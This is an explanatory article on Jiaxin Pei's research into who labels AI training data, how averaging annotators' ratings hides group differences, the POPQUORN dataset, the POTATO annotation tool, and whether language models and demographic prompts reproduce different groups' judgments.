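# Jiaxin Pei's research on who labels AI training data and whose judgments the labels record

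## Pei's career and early work: turning people's ratings into a single score

Jiaxin Pei is an assistant professor in the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin who researches language technology. Much of Pei's published work is about the people who label text so that computers can learn from it. It examines how to collect their judgments, how far those judgments agree, and what happens when a model learns from them. The subject matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, because developers train language models partly on human judgments of what a good answer looks like. If other people would have judged differently, the choice of who judges affects the model.

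Pei earned an undergraduate degree at Wuhan University in 2019 and a doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2024, according to UT Austin School of Information's *Jiaxin Pei*. Pei's doctoral adviser, David Jurgens, coauthored every early study described below. Pei then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, working with Alex Pentland, Diyi Yang and Erik Brynjolfsson, according to Stanford HAI's *Jiaxin Pei*. Pei has since joined the faculty of UT Austin's School of Information, which welcomed Pei in August in *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool’s Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026). Pei's newer projects tend to study AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, and examine what the agents cost and whom they serve.

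### How judgments become training data

An annotator, or rater, reads texts and gives them labels or scores, which developers use to train or test AI. Some labelling tasks have right answers, such as marking the verbs in a sentence. Others are subjective tasks, where two careful people can disagree about something like how offensive a comment is without either being wrong. To get one label per text, called an aggregate label, researchers usually average the ratings or take the majority's choice. They also report inter-annotator agreement, often as Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement among the raters and E is the disagreement expected by chance, so full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

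Chatbots depend on a related kind of label. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trains it further to follow requests, producing an instruction-tuned model. In one common method, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request, and their choices are called human feedback data. The developer uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores. People read few of these answers, so the annotators' preferences affect the finished system through the reward model's single score.

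Researchers who doubt that a single score can represent everyone work on pluralistic alignment, which means building AI that reflects the range of people's values and judgments. An easier approach is to change only the model's instructions. These can include a persona, which is a role such as "You are a lawyer". Sociodemographic prompting tells the model to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age or education would. Pei's early studies predate most of this debate, and each reduces several people's judgments of a text to one score or category.

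### Intimacy, from two annotators to raters in ten languages

In *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, Pei and Jurgens (2020) measured how intimate questions are. They gathered 2,247 questions from the discussion site Reddit and another 150 from books, films and Twitter. They used a method called best-worst scaling, in which annotators see four questions at a time and pick the most and the least intimate instead of giving each a number. The most intimate question ranks above the other three, and the middle two rank above the least intimate, so two picks settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two.

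A ranking algorithm turned these comparisons into a score for each question, from −1 for the least intimate to 1 for the most. It uses a model from choice theory in which every question *i* has a hidden strength *w<sub>i</sub>* and beats question *j* with probability *w<sub>i</sub>* / (*w<sub>i</sub>* + *w<sub>j</sub>*). The algorithm estimates the strengths that best fit the recorded choices, without accounting for who made each choice.

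Two annotators made all the choices, after three rounds of training in which they discussed every disagreement. They both labelled 212 of the sets, with an alpha of 0.548, and divided the rest between them. Pei and Jurgens argue that alpha understates the quality of the data. When all four questions in a set are equally bland, annotators pick arbitrarily, which lowers alpha without harming the final scores. They prefer a split-half test, which divides the sets at random, scores the questions separately from each half, and correlates the two results. The correlation was 0.776 (Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none). The point about bland sets is a good one, but the split-half figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each random half mixes both annotators' choices, so the scores can be stable even if the two people have consistently different ideas of intimacy.

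A language model trained on the scores predicted them well for Reddit questions it had not seen (r = 0.87) and less well for questions from books (0.67), Twitter (0.66) and films (0.52). Pei and Jurgens then used it to score 80.5 million questions. Questions from men to other men were the least intimate, both in real conversations and in fiction. Twitter users asked close contacts and complete strangers more intimate questions than they asked acquaintances. On Reddit, people with throwaway accounts asked more intimate questions than other users of the same forum. Pei and Jurgens made the Reddit comparison with mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that estimates differences between groups while giving each forum its own baseline. Studies of annotators that use this method give each text or each rater a baseline instead.

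As a check, the same two annotators compared 300 pairs of machine-scored questions, and they agreed with the model's order for 89% of the pairs. So the model had learned their sense of intimacy. But a check by the same pair can't establish whether two other people would have ranked the 80.5 million questions the same way.

The follow-up, *SemEval-2023 Task 9*, used far more raters. SemEval is a recurring set of competitions in which organisers publish labelled texts and teams build systems to predict labels that the organisers hold back. Pei, Silva and colleagues had people rate tweets in ten languages from 1 (not intimate at all) to 5 (very intimate). They recruited native speakers of each language through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Seven people rated each tweet and were told to use their own subjective judgment. In pilot rounds, raters agreed about as much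 on the simpler five-point scale (alpha 0.38) as with best-worst scaling (0.36).

After collecting the ratings, the organisers excluded raters who failed attention tests. If a tweet had at least five ratings, they dropped the highest and the lowest and averaged the rest. For example, if seven people rate a tweet 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, dropping the 5 and one of the 1s gives a score of 2.2. This protects the score from careless raters, but it also discards the rating of a sincere reader who found the tweet very intimate.

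The forty-five teams that entered could train their systems on English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French and Chinese. The organisers added Arabic, Dutch, Korean and Hindi only for the test, to see how well a system performs in languages for which it has had no labelled examples.

| Language | Tweets in the dataset | Split-half correlation of the raters' scores | Highest correlation any team reached |
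|---|---|---|---|
| Six training languages | 11,861 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Arabic | 407 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 413 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Korean | 411 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 280 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The systems' performance held up in Arabic and Dutch but not in Korean and Hindi. Noisy ratings are a poor explanation, because the Hindi raters' averages were about as stable as the English ones. For the four languages absent from the training data, the organisers kept only tweets that raters scored fairly similarly, which removed 40% of the Hindi tweets. The systems therefore failed on Hindi tweets that raters largely agreed about. Pei and colleagues suggest that the scores may have a different distribution in those languages. The systems might also process Hindi poorly, or Hindi speakers might judge intimacy differently, and the competition gives no way to separate these explanations.

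The raters came from 73 countries and regions, and after the task each filled in a survey on gender, age, religion, country, education and occupation. But the organisers released only the aggregate label for each tweet. They acknowledged that people may perceive intimacy differently depending on gender, age and culture, and said they planned to publish the background data later.

### Certainty in science news

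Between the two intimacy projects Pei worked on a question with more public bite: do journalists overstate what scientists find? Earlier researchers had often measured certainty by counting hedges, words such as "might" and "possibly". Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had annotators rate how certain each finding sounded overall, on a six-point scale, and then mark separately whether the wording was certain or uncertain about each of six aspects:

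- number: a specific quantity ("approximately 250 people" is uncertain);
- extent: the size of a change, or the share that something makes up;
- probability: whether something will happen, or is linked to something else;
- condition: the circumstances on which the finding depends;
- framing: how firmly the writer stands behind it ("we suspect" against "we conclude");
- suggestion: what the public or other scientists should do next.

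Counting hedges was a weak substitute for asking people how certain a sentence sounded. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with its rated certainty (r = 0.55), since a writer can express doubt without hedge words, for example by calling for more research into whether a link is causal. Doubt about probability or suggestion sharply lowered the overall rating, while doubt about number or extent had little effect.

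Agreement was high for a task of this kind, with an alpha of 0.67 for overall certainty and an average of 0.57 across the aspects. This was partly because of how Pei and Jurgens chose and trained their annotators. They recruited at a US university, kept the people whose ratings agreed well with their own, and took them through four more rounds of practice and discussion to build consensus. Someone who consistently judged certainty differently was unlikely to stay on. For the final labels, Pei and Jurgens averaged the ratings of overall certainty and took the majority's choice for each aspect.

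Pei and Jurgens used a model trained on these labels to compare how certain 6,586 findings sounded in a paper's abstract and in a news story about the paper. The news versions were less certain, whereas earlier studies had found that journalists removed scientists' caution. Reporters were vaguer about numbers in particular, perhaps because lay readers find "roughly" easier than an exact figure. The comparison used only the papers' abstracts. It also matched findings by shared words, so it would usually have missed stories that rewrote a finding from scratch, where exaggeration is likely.

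In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems. They collected human ratings of 3,600 pairs of findings and trained a model to recognise the same finding in different words. Across 1.1 million matched pairs, this time drawn from the full text of papers, journalists again played down findings from abstracts but overstated findings from limitations sections. The 2021 result therefore holds for abstracts, but it doesn't show that journalists avoid overstating findings in general.

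### What an average can hide

In all four projects, the researchers wanted a single score and treated disagreement mostly as noise. Wright and colleagues went furthest in removing it. They statistically estimated each annotator's competence and dropped the weakest annotators. Where the ratings of a pair still varied widely, they replaced the outliers with their own expert ratings before averaging. This is defensible for their task, because a rater can simply be mistaken about whether two sentences report the same scientific finding. Intimacy is harder to treat this way, because there is no expert answer to replace an outlier with.

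Suppose one group of people would rate a tweet 3 on average and another group 2, with individual ratings varying around each average. Averaging many ratings nearly eliminates the effect of that individual variation, which is why it is done, but the result still depends on the mix of raters. The tweet scores 2.8 if four in five raters come from the first group and 2.2 if one in five does. Hiring more raters in the same proportions only gives a more precise estimate of the same score. A split-half test will also show excellent agreement, because both halves contain roughly the same mix of people.

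Alpha also cannot distinguish careless raters from raters who really disagree, since both bring it below 1. The 0.48 that Pei and colleagues report for English tweets could reflect carelessness, real disagreement or both. Telling them apart requires a record of who gave each rating, which Pei and Jurgens published for several tasks in 2023 as POPQUORN.

### POTATO

Keeping ratings and raters' details together is partly a software problem. Pei, Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) presented POTATO, short for "portable text annotation tool", a free, open-source tool that they had developed and used over two years. A researcher writes one configuration file that specifies where the texts are, what to ask annotators and what form the answers take. The 2022 version offered eight forms, including rating scales, checkboxes, best-worst choices, free text and marked passages. The researcher can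 also add keyboard shortcuts, pop-up definitions of the labels and automatic highlighting of chosen keywords. POTATO then runs as a website on the researcher's own machine or server.

The tool stores each annotator's labels and the time spent on each item. Researchers can add survey pages before or after the task, using ready-made templates for consent and demographic questions. They can also insert attention tests or require a qualifying test. Pei and colleagues compared the tool with nine other annotation tools and reported that none had any of these functions. One reason they gave for including survey pages was evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect the bias of the labels and the fairness of models trained on them.

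POTATO can recruit workers through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers follow a link that contains their platform ID, so they can start the task without making a new account. According to its code repository, POTATO later added a feature that manages Prolific tasks automatically.

Jurgens is a coauthor of every project that Pei and colleagues listed in 2022 as using POTATO. These include the studies of intimacy, certainty and science news, as well as work on how tweets frame immigration, on condolences on Reddit and on replies in the form of animated images. The evidence that the tool saves time is thin, because it comes from a single annotator who had already labelled more than 1,000 items of each kind. This annotator worked roughly 30 to 50% faster with POTATO than with Excel and two specialised tools, but on short texts was about as fast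 with a third, Doccano. Much of the gain seems to come from the shortcuts and highlights. Pei and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too heavily on highlighted keywords, which would carry the researcher's own biases into the labels.

The tool has since expanded beyond text. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026), which Pei did not co-author, describes 39 types of annotation task covering images, audio, video and the output of AI agents. According to Potato's *Release Notes*, version 2.6.0 lets annotators correct the record of an agent's steps and turn the result into training data for language models, which makes their corrections a form of human feedback. *Potato 2.0* also introduces a workflow for building a dataset without a large team. One annotator refines a language model's instructions and checks the cases the model is least sure about, while the model gradually takes over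 more of the labelling. With only one annotator, a researcher cannot calculate agreement between people.

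## The POPQUORN experiment: do annotators' backgrounds change their labels?

POPQUORN is a public set of about 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people in the United States, with details of who gave each one. Pei and Jurgens (2023) describe it in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* They recruited the annotators through Prolific, in samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race, and built the tasks with POTATO. There were four:

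- offensiveness: 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), about 50 comments each;
- question answering: people read a passage and highlighted the words that answered a question about it;
- rewriting: 257 people rewrote emails from the energy company Enron to sound more polite, which produced 2,346 new versions;
- politeness: 506 people rated the new versions and 1,372 original emails from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite), as if a colleague had sent them.

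The tasks differ in how clearly an answer can be wrong. In question answering, the passage contains the answer, and someone who highlights other words has made a mistake. Rating offensiveness or politeness is subjective. Rewriting an email to be polite falls in between, since many versions can be good but a rewrite can still fail. Most rewrites seem to have succeeded, since raters gave the originals 2.8 on average and the rewrites 3.6. Agreement on the two rating tasks was low, with an alpha of 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

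Prolific supported the study and had a stake in its result. Denison (2023), writing for the company in *Potato and Prolific*, says that Prolific and the researchers chose the tasks together. The article presents the findings as a reason to recruit annotators carefully and ends by directing readers to the sales team. Prolific's stake is a reason to check the analysis, and other researchers can do so because the individual ratings are public.

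Pei and Jurgens removed the annotators whom a statistical model scored as least competent, according to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024). This probably made group differences harder to find. The model infers competence largely from agreement with other annotators, so this step may have removed people who sincerely disagreed along with those who were careless.

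### What the ratings showed

Pei and Jurgens analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects regression that gave each text its own baseline. Each figure below is the estimated difference, in points on the five-point scale, between two groups' ratings of the same text, with the other background traits held constant.

| Group | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.184 | +0.192 |
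| White | Asian | −0.104 | +0.060 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.405 | no significant difference |
| Women | Men | no significant difference | −0.042 |
| Ages 60–64 | Ages 18–25 | +0.309 | +0.249 |
| College degree | High school | no significant difference | −0.145 |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. For offensiveness, the gap between Black and White annotators is 0.184 + 0.104, or about 0.29 points. For politeness, every older age group gave higher ratings than the youngest. Pei and Jurgens connect the education effect to social status, because more educated people tend to have higher standing and may expect more courtesy. This is plausible, but they did not measure status.

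Black annotators and people in their early sixties gave higher ratings on both scales, judging the comments more offensive and the emails more polite. These may be real differences in how people read the texts. Some groups might also choose higher numbers more often, whatever the question. Both scales run from "not at all" to "very", which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Reversing some questions, such as asking how rude an email is instead of how polite, would help.

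Performance on question answering also differed by race and age, and to a smaller degree by education, with graduate-degree holders doing better. Pei and Jurgens attribute these differences to opportunity and practice. They link the racial gaps to known inequalities in schooling and income, and the age trend to research showing that reading ability rises moderately with age. They suggest that people with graduate degrees more often have jobs that involve a lot of reading. They did not test these explanations, but the result matters for interpreting the other tasks because a group difference in a regression can reflect skill as well as viewpoint, and only the nature of the task indicates which is more likely. In question answering, a developer would want to correct the mistakes rather than preserve them as another perspective.

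### Why a balanced pool is not enough

Pei and Jurgens recommend collecting labels from a demographically balanced pool, but this does little if the developer then averages the labels. Suppose 87 White and 13 Black annotators rate a comment, roughly reflecting the Black share of the US population. If the White annotators average 2.00 and the Black annotators 2.29, matching the gap in POPQUORN, the overall average is about 2.04.

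The label is the pool's average, 0.87 × 2.00 + 0.13 × 2.29, or about 2.04. This is only 0.04 above the label an all-White pool would give and 0.25 below the Black annotators' average, so a model trained on it would learn something very close to the White average. With equal numbers from each group, the label would be about 2.15, halfway between the two groups' averages.

Jurgens warned in *Building reliable AI models requires understanding the people behind the datasets* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) that representative samples alone will keep marginalising some groups unless developers account for the differences between groups. Releasing individual labels matters more than balancing the pool of annotators, because a developer can then calculate each group's average, change how much weight each group gets or find the comments people disagree about. This works only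 if enough people from each group rated each text, which was not the case in POPQUORN's offensiveness data.

### Fifty ratings from one person

The regressions have a more basic problem. Pei and Jurgens included a baseline for each text but not for each annotator. Some people find most things offensive and others almost nothing, and that tendency affects all fifty of a person's ratings. Without that baseline, the analysis treats the fifty ratings as independent evidence about the person's group. A few unusually strict people in a small group can then look like strong evidence of a group difference.

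In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested this by reproducing the offensiveness regression, then running it again with a baseline for each annotator as well as each text. The table shows the estimates with their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary between samples of people.

| Difference in offensiveness rating | Baseline for each text only | Baselines for texts and annotators | p-value in the second model |
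|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| White and Asian | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.46 |
| Hispanic and Asian | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) | 0.16 |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) | 0.29 |

The estimates barely changed, but the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6, and none of the differences remained significant. The lower ratings from people aged 25 to 39 came closest, with p-values of 0.06 to 0.08. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the 13,036 ratings provide about as much information on group differences as 1,000 independent ones would.

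A sample of 262 people is too small to measure most of these differences well, particularly for small groups, so these results don't show that the groups rate alike. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) count 197 White annotators and 65 others in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They do not divide the 65 further, but the standard errors allow a rough estimate, because a smaller group gives a less precise average. The errors are consistent with about 35 Black, 20 Asian and only five or six Hispanic annotators. The largest racial difference in the study, the −0.405 for Hispanic annotators, seems to come from a handful of people. A sample can match the population on race and still include few Hispanic people, since US statistics have traditionally recorded Hispanic origin separately.

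The politeness regression also lacks annotator baselines, but its larger sample of 506 people makes its evidence stronger. If its standard errors grew by the same factor of 3.6, the effect of a college degree and several of the age effects would remain significant, but the differences between women and men and between Black and Asian annotators would not.

### Whose judgments does an older dataset record?

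The 1,500 comments came from Ruddit, a dataset that already had an offensiveness score for each comment. Pei and Jurgens compared those scores with the averages from their own annotators. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and only about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that White people had probably labelled Ruddit, and that its scores might largely reflect White views of what is offensive.

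However, the groups' averages were not equally reliable. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a comment had six or seven White raters on average but only about two from all the other groups combined. On the estimates above, it had roughly one Black rater and often no Asian rater. Averages based on fewer ratings are noisier, and noise lowers a correlation even when everyone holds the same views.

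The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is the alpha of 0.29, the reliability is 0.71 for six raters and 0.29 for one. Correlations are proportional to the square root of reliability. So if six raters' averages correlate with Ruddit at 0.66, one rater with the same views should correlate at about 0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71), or 0.42. Two raters' averages should correlate at about 0.53.

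The correlations for Black and Asian annotators are thus close to what we would expect if they agreed with White annotators about which comments are worst. Ruddit's labellers may still have been mostly White, but these correlations are poor evidence of it. The correlation for all annotators combined was 0.67, slightly higher than for White annotators alone, which also fits the explanation that more raters mean less noise. A fairer comparison would pick one White rater per comment at random and correlate those single ratings with Ruddit's.

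A correlation also doesn't reflect how high a group's ratings are overall. If Black annotators rated every comment 0.29 points higher than White annotators, both groups would correlate equally well with Ruddit. Ruddit's creators used best-worst scaling, as Pei did in his first intimacy study, and that method gives no absolute level of offensiveness. The correlations and the regression therefore measure different things, and a problem with one does not determine whether the other is sound.

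The Black–White gap in the regression may well be real. Maurer and colleagues' refitted regression doesn't test it directly, because it compares each racial group with Asian annotators, a group of only about 20 whose estimates are imprecise. Based on the same standard errors, the estimated Black–White gap is 0.29, with an uncertainty of about 0.10. That gap would pass the usual significance test on its own, though less convincingly after allowing for the study's many other comparisons. Schäfer and colleagues, who included annotator baselines, found that two language models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, which indirectly supports a Black–White gap.

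There is also evidence against it. Maurer and colleagues' main analysis, which compared other racial groups with White annotators and gave each annotator a separate baseline, found no clear effect of any background trait by itself. But that analysis considered 455 possible effects and was designed to push weak or uncertain ones towards zero, so it could easily miss a gap of this size. A study with a few hundred Black annotators could settle the question.

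Even if all the estimates are right, an annotator's background explains little about any single rating. Hu and Collier (2024) calculated in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that demographics account for 2.9% of the variation in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in its politeness ratings. The text accounts for about 29% and 44%, respectively. Most of the rest comes from individual differences, shifting moods, carelessness and other unrecorded factors. A small demographic effect can still matter for an aggregate label, because individual variation largely averages out.

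### Other studies of raters' backgrounds

Hu and Collier compared ten datasets and found that annotators' recorded traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in labels, with POPQUORN towards the lower end. The highest figure came from a toxicity dataset that recorded annotators' attitudes and online habits as well as their demographics. Demographics alone explained 9.1% in a study of irony with annotators from five countries. For comparison, similar traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans reported voting in the 2012 presidential election.

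Studies of offensive language disagree about whether background matters, partly because they use different texts. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) ran two online studies of how race, gender and political leaning relate to toxicity ratings, separating anti-Black statements, African American English and vulgar language. More conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaging over both kinds of text would have partly cancelled these differences. Maurer and colleagues list the paper among those that found no effect of basic demographics, while Hu and Collier cite it as evidence that background matters.

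Maurer and colleagues also describe work by Larimore and colleagues (2021), who found that the effect of annotators' race depended on whether a text contained racial slurs or concerned topics such as police brutality. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no differences between men's and women's labels across several tasks, which agrees with POPQUORN's result for offensiveness.

Differences between countries can be larger. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels of sexism in tweets and found no significant effect of gender or age. But the odds that annotators from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 6% of those for the comparison group. Differences between the tweets still accounted for 92% of the variation. POPQUORN cannot show such regional effects because its sample is from the US.

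Maurer and colleagues checked whether such patterns repeat with new people. They used D3CODE, a dataset in which 4,309 annotators from several countries rated comments for toxicity, and randomly divided the annotators into two similar halves. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves. One of these was the effect of how much importance people placed on protecting others from harm, which is a moral attitude rather than a demographic trait. In another dataset, only annotators' opinions about the particular comment, such as whether a site should remove it, had a consistent effect by themselves. Asking for those opinions is close to asking for the toxicity rating twice, so they explain little about why annotators disagree.

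Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Demographics* that annotators' backgrounds seem to affect their labels most when the text concerns their own group, as with LGBTQ annotators and homophobic comments. They also find that knowing which annotator gave a rating helps predict it far more than knowing that annotator's demographics.

POPQUORN's regressions estimate a constant difference between groups across all texts, so they could miss differences that depend on the content. If a group rated one comment in ten one point higher than everyone else and agreed about the other nine, its overall difference would be only 0.1 points. Maurer and colleagues found a content-dependent difference in POPQUORN's offensiveness data. Ratings rose more steeply with the number of hateful words among older annotators than among younger ones.

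## Tests on language models: whose ratings they reproduce, and whether prompts or training change that

POPQUORN links each rating to details about the person who gave it, so researchers can also use it to check whether a language model's ratings are closer to one group's than another's. Developers increasingly use models in place of human annotators. If a model rates texts much as one group would, replacing a mixed pool of people with that model removes the other groups' judgments. Pei and others have tested two ways a developer might try to restore them, which are naming a group in the prompt and training a model on annotators' backgrounds.

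### Whose ratings models match by default

Sun, Choi and colleagues, including Pei and Jurgens, tested language models on POPQUORN in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023). The final version (2025) covers nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model rated the comments for offensiveness and the emails for politeness, without any information about the annotators. A model's error for a group was the absolute difference between its rating of a text and the group's average rating.

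For both politeness and offensiveness, all nine models predicted White annotators' ratings with smaller errors than those of Black or Asian annotators. Gender mattered less. Most models were closer to women's ratings of politeness, but only one showed a gender difference on offensiveness.

This way of measuring error makes a model look less accurate for groups with fewer raters, because their averages are noisier. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, even a model that predicts every group's true average will miss the recorded average of *k* raters by about 0.8/√*k* points. POPQUORN has roughly six White raters and one Black rater per comment, which gives errors of about 0.33 and 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues report that the Black and Asian averages vary more, but their regression does not correct for this.

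Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) did correct for it in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, released in September. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on POPQUORN's two rating tasks and on the English tweets from Pei's intimacy project. Eleven of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned forms. For each text, they compared the probability a model gave to each of the five possible ratings with the share of a group's annotators who chose that rating.

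Whole distributions contain information that averages lose. Four men rated one of the Reddit comments 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagreed far more. To compare two distributions, let *P<sub>k</sub>* and *Q<sub>k</sub>* be the shares of ratings at or below *k* in each. The distance between them is

|*P*<sub>1</sub> − *Q*<sub>1</sub>| + |*P*<sub>2</sub> − *Q*<sub>2</sub>| + |*P*<sub>3</sub> − *Q*<sub>3</sub>| + |*P*<sub>4</sub> − *Q*<sub>4</sub>|,

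and the match score is 1 minus a quarter of that distance. For the men and women above, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so the match is 0.75.

Without any demographic prompt, the average match was higher for White than for Black annotators, by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned ones. Occhipinti and colleagues then kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, so that every group had the same number of raters, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Most of the gap disappeared in base models. It shrank in instruction-tuned models, but every one of them still matched White annotators better.

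Instruction-tuned models therefore match White annotators' ratings more closely than Black annotators', and rater numbers do not explain the gap, although its size is uncertain. The gap also varies by task. Before the correction for rater numbers, all twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White annotators on politeness and intimacy, but only nine were on offensiveness. Even with equal numbers of ratings per text, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings come from only about 35 people, who may not be typical.

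Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful language, including POPQUORN. When they correlated the models' labels with each group's average rating, only the gap between White and Black annotators was consistent across datasets. The models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth. They matched Hispanic annotators better than White ones in one dataset and worse in two others.

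Alipour and colleagues also used all 219,359 individual ratings to test what predicts whether a model's rating exactly matches a given annotator's. Gender, race and the choice of dataset explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors don't help). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added the rating itself, the difficulty of the text, the annotator's strictness compared with others who rated the same text, and the annotator's agreement with their own group.

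Part of that rise is automatic, because if a model tends to give high ratings, people who also give high ratings will match it more often, whatever their reasons. Strictness may also be one of the ways groups differ, so adjusting for it can hide part of a real group difference. Even with all these adjustments, the odds of an exact match were 11% lower for Black than for White annotators. This comparison avoids noisy group averages, though it doesn't include a separate baseline for each annotator. Together with Schäfer and colleagues' earlier finding, it makes the White–Black difference the best-supported result in this literature. Claims about gender and other ethnic groups have much weaker support.

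### Naming a group in the prompt

In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues asked models questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Naming the group improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Asian and Black annotators' offensiveness ratings, but it did not improve GPT-4's predictions for Black annotators. It made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings.

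Noisy averages are less of a concern here, because each comparison uses the same group average with and without the group's name in the prompt. Refusals are a bigger concern, because GPT-3.5 and the Tulu 2 models often refused to rate offensiveness, especially when the prompt named Black people, so the comparison leaves out some of the most sensitive texts.

Occhipinti and colleagues avoided refusals by reading the probabilities of the five answers directly. In instruction-tuned models, a prompt describing the annotator as Black lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The match score divides the distance between predicted and real ratings by four, so a drop of 0.074 means the predictions moved about 0.3 points further from the real ratings. A prompt describing a Black woman lowered the match on offensiveness the most, by 0.087.

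The table shows the models' errors on offensiveness. For each group, it gives the actual difference from the average of all annotators, then the change in the models' average rating when the prompt named that group. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 equals 0.2 points on the original five-point scale.

| Group named | Actual difference | Change in instruction-tuned models | Change in base models |
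|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

Instruction-tuned models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators by about half. They also raised their ratings when asked to answer as a woman, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of who takes offence. Rewording the prompt to present the annotator's background as a first-person statement in an interview reduced the match further. Larger models matched annotators better overall but gained no more from demographic prompts than small ones.

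In base models, by contrast, naming a group improved the match with every group. But much of this improvement had little to do with the groups. Base models initially rated the comments as more offensive than people did, and most demographic prompts lowered the ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general. Similarly, models initially rated the emails as much less polite than people did, so prompts that raised the ratings improved the match. Fewer than half of the prompts moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

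On offensiveness, however, the base models rated comments 0.075 higher when the prompt named Black annotators than when it named White ones, close to the actual gap of 0.070. With instruction-tuned models, the gap was 0.106. On politeness, both kinds of model got the direction of the gap wrong. Because the base and instruction-tuned models share the same original training, the further training is a likely source of the exaggeration on offensiveness. That further training usually has several stages, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

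A fuller description of the annotator might seem a natural remedy. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested this in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, a July study of five open models and five tasks. They tried every combination of the attributes recorded in each dataset, up to nine at once. Agreement with annotators generally peaked at one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included them all. Demographic prompts helped most widely on toxicity, where four of the five models improved. Mistral's agreement, for example, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. (The measure is weighted kappa, which like alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance.)

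The peak is partly due to the number of possible combinations. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report the best result for each number of attributes, and the best of 56 results will tend to beat a single result even if none of the attributes matters. That bias cannot explain their results on POPQUORN's politeness ratings, where four of the five models did best with no demographic information. Adding race lowered agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.244 to 0.101 for DeepSeek. On offensiveness, adding race raised agreement for two of the models.

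### Training a model on annotators' backgrounds

Prompting relies on the associations a model already has with a group. Training could replace these associations with evidence of how people in the group rated texts. Orlikowski and colleagues, including Pei and Jurgens, tested this with five datasets: POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, the English intimacy ratings, and ratings of the sentiment of tweets and the safety of chatbot conversations. Together they contain 147,297 annotations of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people, and record each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

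They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular person gave to a particular text. Each version received one of four inputs:

- the text alone;
- the text and the annotator's four attributes;
- the text and an ID number unique to the annotator;
- the text, the attributes and the ID.

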